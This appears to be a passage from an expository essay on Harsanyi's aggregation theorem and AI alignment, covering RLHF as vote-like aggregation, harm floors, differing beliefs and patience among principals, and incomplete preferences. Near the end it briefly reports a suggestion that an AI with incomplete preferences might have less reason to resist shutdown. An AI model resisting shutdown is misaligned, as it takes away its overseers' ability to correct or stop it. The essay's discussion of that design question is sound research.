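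Harsanyi's theorem, however, treats maximizing an expectation as a requirement of rationality, whereas here it is a property of the training method. The result therefore concerns what a single reward function can express, and it gives no reason to think that a designer's objectives ought to add up. No single reward function can express maximin, unless one of the original rewards is always the lowest. Except in degenerate cases, it also cannot express a goal that puts one reward strictly first and uses a second only to break ties. For example, if an agent can repeatedly earn a point of either of two rewards, its best next step under maximin may depend on which reward it has less of so far, and a reward for the current state and action need not record this. Skalse and Abate regard this as a limitation of single rewards and sketch other ways to train agents. Since the result gives no reason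 to give up maximin, a designer who wants it should use one of those methods.

The result also depends on requiring the reward function to reproduce the designer's whole ranking of policies. If the designer cares only about which policy comes first, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function makes it the best.

### Pareto-optimal choices without fixed weights

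The difference between ranking every option and choosing one best option also matters for a result that writers on AI often credit to Harsanyi. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe his theorem as showing that if the principals share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. (Their own main result is about principals whose beliefs differ.) Stuart Russell's slides (Future of Life Institute, 2019) contain a similar summary. But the lemma that Critch and Russell prove, that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes some weighted sum, does not need Harsanyi's premises about the social preference.

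The proof is geometric. Because the AI can choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can give Ann and Bob form a region without dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the edge of this region, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives weights for which no other policy has a higher weighted sum. Conversely, a policy that maximizes a sum with positive weights must be Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped one person and hurt nobody would raise the sum. The converse can fail if a weight is zero, since an AI that gives Bob no weight may waste things that only Bob wants.

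The lemma deals with one menu of policies at a time, so the weights can change between menus. Suppose an AI divides an hour of its time between Ann and Bob to maximize the product of their expected utilities, x and y. Today a full hour is worth 1 to either of them, so the options lie on the line x + y = 1, and the AI chooses (0.5, 0.5). Tomorrow Ann has a more important task, so a full hour is worth 3 to her on the same scale but still 1 to Bob. The options now lie on x + 3y = 3, and the AI chooses (1.5, 0.5), which is again half an hour each.

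Both choices are Pareto-optimal, so each maximizes some weighted sum. But today's choice requires equal weights, while tomorrow's requires Bob's weight to be three times Ann's. An AI that kept equal weights would give Ann the whole hour tomorrow, for a total of 3 instead of 2. An AI can therefore make Pareto-optimal choices every day without maximizing any fixed weighted sum. Harsanyi's theorem excludes this AI only because the theorem assumes that the social preference satisfies independence, so designers who want only Pareto-optimality don't need an AI that maximizes a fixed weighted sum.

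Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans to pick the best compromise among three health policies. When multiplying people's benefits favored a different policy from adding them, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. However, the policies offered dollars, minutes, days or years of life, and adding utilities can also favor equal shares of these if each extra unit matters less to a person than the one before.

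### Learning from many people's feedback

Developers of language models combine the preferences of thousands of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard method treats all comparisons as if they came from one person. It assumes that people choose the higher-scoring answer more often when the gap between the two scores is larger, from 50% of the time with no gap to 73% with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3.

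Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, allow each person to have different utilities and want the reward to reflect the average. They cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify this aim but note in a footnote that their utilities are "over deterministic outcomes, rather than stochastic prospects (lotteries)". The utilities in RLHF measure how consistently people choose between answers, not which gambles they would accept.

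If Ann reads carefully and Bob clicks in a hurry, Ann's scores will be further apart than Bob's, even if they would accept the same gambles. Averaging the scores then gives Ann more influence. The statistical model assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, and this assumption takes the place of the comparison between people that the theorem does not provide.

Even if the average score is the right target, standard RLHF can fail to maximize it. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users gain 1 from an option compared with the status quo, and the other 30% lose 3. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the status quo is better. But the majority choose the option 73% of the time and the minority 5%, so it wins about 53% of comparisons. The reward model gives it a positive reward of about 0.1, and RLHF picks it. If the minority lost 30 instead of 3, the average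 would fall to −8.3, but the option would still win 51% of comparisons.

RLHF aggregates something closer to votes than to utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when nothing ties the model to its original behavior, RLHF matches the Borda rule from voting theory, which here picks the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee the highest average utility if each person makes only one comparison. An option that wins 53% of its comparisons may be the wrong choice, but it would win just as often if every user mildly favored it, with a score of 0.1, and then choosing it would be right.

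Aouad and colleagues also show that when the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, RLHF recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. The variance is 0.20 for someone who chooses one answer 73% of the time and 0.05 for someone who chooses it 95% of the time. As an unintended result, people with stronger preferences get less weight.

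Their alternative trains the reward model to predict which answer wins more comparisons, but not by how much. This ranks answers by their average score if people's scores are spread symmetrically around the average. They tested it on 200 simulated people, based on surveys of real Americans, with GPT-4o-mini supplying their preferences over 43,834 pairs of answers. Compared with standard RLHF, the method reduced the angle between the learned reward and the true average from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs that the two ranked differently from 12% to 8%. In the 70-to-30 example, however, the scores are not symmetric, and the method makes the same mistake as RLHF because the option with the lower average score still wins 53% of comparisons.

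Ease of learning also gives no reason to prefer the average. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a method that learns a separate reward for each group and mainly maximizes the product of the groups' rewards. Maximizing the average, or the result for the worst-off group, gives the same statistical rate of learning, so the choice among the three is an ethical one.

### Limits on individual harm

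*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of people's scores. These scores come from noisy comparisons, so they differ from the theorem's utilities. The paper proves that if users ask the same mix of questions as in training, an RLHF model has the same average effect on each person as a lottery that, for each question, randomly picks one of the people who supplied the feedback and follows that person's choice. Whoever recruits these people therefore influences how much each group counts.

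To limit harm, the same paper proposes that the designer maximize the weighted sum only among models that keep each person's expected result above a floor. With a floor of 0, nobody's expected result may be worse than if the model answered at random.

Suppose a model repeatedly faces one yes-or-no question. Ann prefers yes by 3 points, Bob prefers no by 1 point, and they have equal weights. Always answering yes gives the highest sum, but it leaves Bob 0.5 points worse off than random answers would. Always answering no leaves Ann 1.5 points worse off. The harm limits therefore permit only a model that answers yes half the time. If the limits are read as a ranking, they place this mixture above both constant answers, as Diamond did with the coin toss, and the independence axiom forbids that. The harm limits therefore conflict with a premise of the theorem that Wojtowicz and colleagues cite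 in support of weighted sums.

They point out that the permitted model still maximizes a weighted sum, with extra weight for people the floor protects. In this example, Bob's weight has to rise from 1 to 3. If he preferred "no" by 2 points, it would only have to rise to 1.5. The weights depend on the question and on the floors, as they did when the AI divided its hour, so the lemma about Pareto-optimal policies applies here, not Harsanyi's theorem.

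Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors, which limit how much any person can lose, using data from 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Without floors, maximizing the sum of people's utilities left some of them worse off than random answers would have, and so did RLHF. The floors prevented losses beyond the chosen limit, but average results fell as the floors became stricter, mainly because a small number of people had floors that were hard to meet. A designer could defend the floors as rights that constrain the AI but are not part of its preferences, which remain a weighted sum. Harsanyi's premises can then still support the sum, but the floors need a separate justification.

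## When people differ in beliefs or patience, or cannot rank outcomes

Harsanyi's theorem uses one set of probabilities for everyone. When people disagree about the probabilities, they may all prefer a plan that no fixed set of weights would produce. Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's color, but before it arrives Alice is 90% sure it is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green.

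If the robot always splits the cake, each person gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum cannot follow it. It splits the cake if each person has between one third and two thirds of the total weight, and otherwise gives everything to the person with more weight, whatever the color. Breaking ties by color doesn't help, because if Alice has exactly one third of the weight, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice never gets more than 20.

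### How the weights shift

The bet does maximize the equally weighted sum of the utilities Alice and Bob expect before the cake arrives. Alice assigns red a probability of 0.9 and Bob assigns it 0.1, so what a plan does if the cake is red adds 0.9 times Alice's utility plus 0.1 times Bob's to the sum. Once the robot sees a red cake, it should therefore act as if Alice's weight were nine times Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200.

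Critch and Russell prove that under every Pareto-optimal policy, the AI starts with a weight for each principal and multiplies it by the probability that principal assigned to what the AI has observed. The AI also uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate how much a decision will benefit that principal. If the principals share the same beliefs, the AI multiplies all the weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes.

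Small differences in belief can lead to large differences in weight. If Alice gives 60% to each of ten events that occur and Bob gives 40%, their initially equal weights become about 58 to 1 in Alice's favor. Someone who gave zero probability to an event that occurs permanently loses all influence.

Critch and Russell hope that AI systems of this kind will make sharing one more attractive, for example to two nations that might otherwise race to build their own. They assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The loser must also honor the bet, and Bob has an obvious reason to ask for half the cake when he sees that it is red.

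### Mongin's impossibility result

A robot that settles the bet ranks giving Alice the whole cake above an equal split if the cake is red, and below it if the cake is green. An agent with one set of probabilities and one utility function for divisions of the cake cannot change its ranking with the color.

Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that the conflict is general. Suppose that Alice, Bob and society each maximize expected utility with their own probabilities, that society satisfies Pareto indifference and strong Pareto, and that Alice and Bob rank at least one pair of options the same way. Then Alice and Bob must have the same probabilities or, apart from the choice of scale, the same utilities.

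In the cake example, Pareto indifference again makes society's expected utility a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's, with weights a and b. Because their beliefs differ, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 9a to b if the cake is red and a to 9b if it is green. If society has a single utility function for divisions of the cake, the two ratios must be equal, so either a or b is zero. Strong Pareto rules out a zero weight, but without it one person can become a dictator.

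Dropping independence for society, as Diamond did, doesn't remove the impossibility here. Mongin and Pivato explain that it remains even if society only has to satisfy statewise dominance, which means that an option is better overall if its outcome is better in every possible state. A planner may rank an equal split above giving everything to one person. The split is then better whether the cake is red or green, so dominance requires the planner to reject the bet that Alice and Bob both want. The product rule ranks the bet above splitting, with a score of 27 × 27 = 729 against 400. But this violates dominance, because once the color is known, giving the cake to one person scores 0 and splitting it still scores 400.

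Society's utility could instead depend on the color, as it does for Critch and Russell's robot. Mongin and Pivato object that society would then have no definite beliefs. The robot acts as if red and green were equally likely and Alice mattered more when the cake was red. It would make the same choices if it gave red a 90% chance and multiplied everyone's weight by nine when the cake was green.

### Agreement based on contradictory beliefs

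Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, respond by limiting the Pareto condition. They imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to a duel that either can still call off. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5, and not fighting at 0. If each is 90% sure that he will win, each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and prefers to fight. But at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances, and their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to favor a duel, not that society should forbid it.

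They therefore apply Pareto indifference only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, and that its probabilities must be a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with weights that add up to one. Making the weights positive requires further conditions.

The condition constrains society's beliefs. Suppose everyone gives an event a 50% chance, but society gives it 60%. One bet pays a good prize if the event happens and a bad one otherwise, and a second bet pays the reverse. Everyone is indifferent between the bets, but society prefers the first, which violates the condition. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to events that people disagree about.

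An AI that followed this approach with equal weights would always split the cake, for a total of 40, because the bet leads to a total of only 30 whatever the color. Critch and Russell's robot would settle the bet because both people wanted it beforehand. That is reasonable if the AI is carrying out a contract between adults who understand the stakes, but harder to defend if it is supposed to look after their interests and has better information than they do. If such an AI knew that red and green were equally likely, it could work out that the bet would give each person 15 on average, compared with 20 from splitting.

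A later condition leads to the same choice without requiring people to agree on probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that people can be wrong in their beliefs but not in their tastes. They count a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for each person. Alice should take the cake bet only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so no shared belief could justify the bet for both.

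Agreement about probabilities can also be misleading. The following example adapts one from Mongin and Pivato. A key is hidden in one of three boxes, and Alice and Bob both start out thinking that it has a 49% chance of being in the left box, 2% in the middle and 49% in the right. Alice then looks in the right box and Bob in the left, and neither finds the key. Alice is now 96% sure that it is on the left, and Bob is 96% sure that it is on the right. They can open either the two outer boxes or the middle one, and both think there is a 96% chance that the key is in one of the outer boxes. The limited Pareto condition therefore applies, and an AI that obeys it opens the outer boxes, even though Alice's and Bob's searches together show that the key is in the middle.

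Averaging their beliefs gives the middle box a 4% chance and leads to the same bad advice. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to pool this private information. An AI in this position should combine the evidence before combining the beliefs.

### Allowing for uncertainty about probabilities

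Allowing people to have ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones removes the conflict only if the ranges overlap. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of red is somewhere between 60% and 90%, and ranks one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well at every probability in this range. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon found in 2016 that with such preferences, the Pareto principle still leads to a weighted sum of utilities, but society's range of probabilities must lie within the range of each person with positive weight. If Bob's range is 10% to 65%, society can use probabilities between 60% and 65%. If his range stops at 50%, society must give Alice or Bob zero weight.

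Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that the problem is worse when people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In this model, each person gives every probability distribution a penalty, zero for the most plausible and higher for less plausible ones. The person ranks one option at least as high as another if, under every distribution, the first option's expected utility falls short of the second's by no more than that distribution's penalty. Nakamura assumes that for each person there is a pair of outcomes that only that person cares about.

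The Pareto principle then requires society's penalty for each distribution to be at least each person's penalty multiplied by their weight. Society's penalty must be zero for some distribution, so everyone with a positive weight must also have a penalty of zero for it, which means they all find it among the most plausible. If Alice finds a 60% chance of red most plausible and Bob finds 59% most plausible, society has to give one of them zero weight, even if they regard nearly the same range as possible. Allowing incomplete preferences therefore isn't enough to preserve the full Pareto principle.

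### Differences in patience

People can also agree about probabilities but differ in how much they care about the future. Suppose each year of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.9 for Alice and by 0.5 for Bob. If they start with equal weights, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 0.9³ to 0.5³, or about 5.8 to 1, for benefits three years away, and about 357 to 1 for benefits ten years away.

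This creates a problem if the AI starts again with equal weights each year. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses at each step between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3, and playing forever is worth 1. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

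Pitis proves that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. The proof assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the expected-utility axioms and that Pareto indifference holds. It also assumes dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent ranks tomorrow's options today as it will rank them tomorrow. The AI must then discount as Alice does when two plans differ only in ways that matter to her, and as Bob does when they differ only in ways that matter to him. It cannot do both with one discount factor and fixed weights unless it ignores either Alice or Bob.

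The solution is to carry the discounting forward in the weights. After the first day of play, the agent in the example should give play a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The combined reward for the same action in the same situation depends on what came before. If the discount factors never change, the agent only needs to track how much time has passed. If they depend on events, it needs to store one extra number for each objective.

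Mongin and Pivato mention a related impossibility theorem by Jackson and Yariv, in which discount rates replace probabilities. The reply to the cake bet is harder to apply here. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake, but they can differ in how much they care about next year without either being mistaken. Pitis asks whether there is an "objective" time preference that an AI should use for everyone, and leaves the question open.

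Consistency also has a drawback. At the start, Bob may care little about the third year, but when it arrives he will care about it as much as he now cares about the present. An AI that keeps its original plan will still be acting on first-year preferences in every later year. Pitis therefore suggests letting the weights drift gradually back toward their starting values, or toward people's new preferences if these have changed. In an example where the agent comes to value occasional play, under one version of this rule it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. Judged by the agent's preferences at the first step, this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for perfect consistency and 2.635 for an agent that ignores the past. An agent can therefore take later preferences into account and still satisfy the earliest ones almost as well as if it had been perfectly consistent.

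### Options that people cannot compare

The expected-utility axioms also require people to rank every pair of options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. You may neither prefer one country nor be indifferent between them. If you were indifferent, an extra $100 in one country would make you prefer that country, but it probably wouldn't.

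A common argument for completeness is that someone with such gaps can be exploited. Suppose Alice cannot compare staying with moving. She might swap staying for moving, then swap moving for staying with $100 less. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up $100 worse off than when she started. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors cite Thornley and Petersen's reply that Alice can refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. She then rejects the second swap and avoids the loss without deciding which country is better, although her choices now depend on what she was offered earlier.

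The same reply applies to AI systems, so Zhi-Xuan and co-authors conclude that neither people nor AI systems have to satisfy the axioms. They add that an AI with gaps in its preferences could reflect people's values more faithfully and might have less reason to resist being shut down. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build AI systems with such gaps at scale.

Zhi-Xuan and co-authors also argue that working out and maximizing humanity's combined preferences would be computationally intractable, and that no company or government able to build an AI to do this would have an incentive to make it impartial. They add that people's answers to a developer's questions need not reflect their welfare. They would prefer many AI systems, each following standards negotiated by the people it affects. These objections count against a single AI planner for everyone, but they don't affect the theorem's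 use for, say, a family that shares a household robot.

Much of the theorem still holds without completeness, the assumption that people can rank any two lotteries. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) let each person have several admissible utility functions and rank one lottery at least as high as another only if all of those functions do. They showed that if society ranks lotteries the same way and obeys the Pareto principle, each of its utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person, plus a constant. Society therefore still adds up utilities when people are unsure how to trade off their values, but it may have several sums that rank some lotteries differently.

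However, this result allows society to discard some of people's doubts. Suppose Alice and Bob have to live in the same country. One of Alice's utility functions gives staying 0.8 and moving 0.3, and the other gives the reverse. Bob's gives staying 0.4 and moving 0.6. With equal weights, the totals for staying and moving are 1.2 and 0.9 using Alice's first function, and 0.7 and 1.4 using her second. The Pareto principle permits an AI to keep only the first pair of totals and tell them to stay, although Alice is undecided and Bob would rather move.

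Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, rule this out by proposing that if nobody ranks one lottery at least as high as another, society must not do so either. Neither Alice nor Bob ranks staying at least as high as moving, so the AI must not either. They prove that if everyone's utility functions all rank some pair of outcomes the same way, this principle holds if and only if society has a weighted sum for every combination of people's utility functions. In the example, an AI that keeps both sums satisfies the principle by leaving the two countries unranked. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) applies the same idea to people with several admissible sets of probabilities.

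The weights can still be zero and can differ from one combination to another, so an AI that follows only Bob's preferences also satisfies the new principle. An AI that keeps both sums takes Alice's indecision more seriously, but its preferences don't determine what it should do when the sums favor different options. It could explain the options and leave the decision to Alice and Bob, as Zhi-Xuan and co-authors think a good assistant should when someone faces a hard choice.
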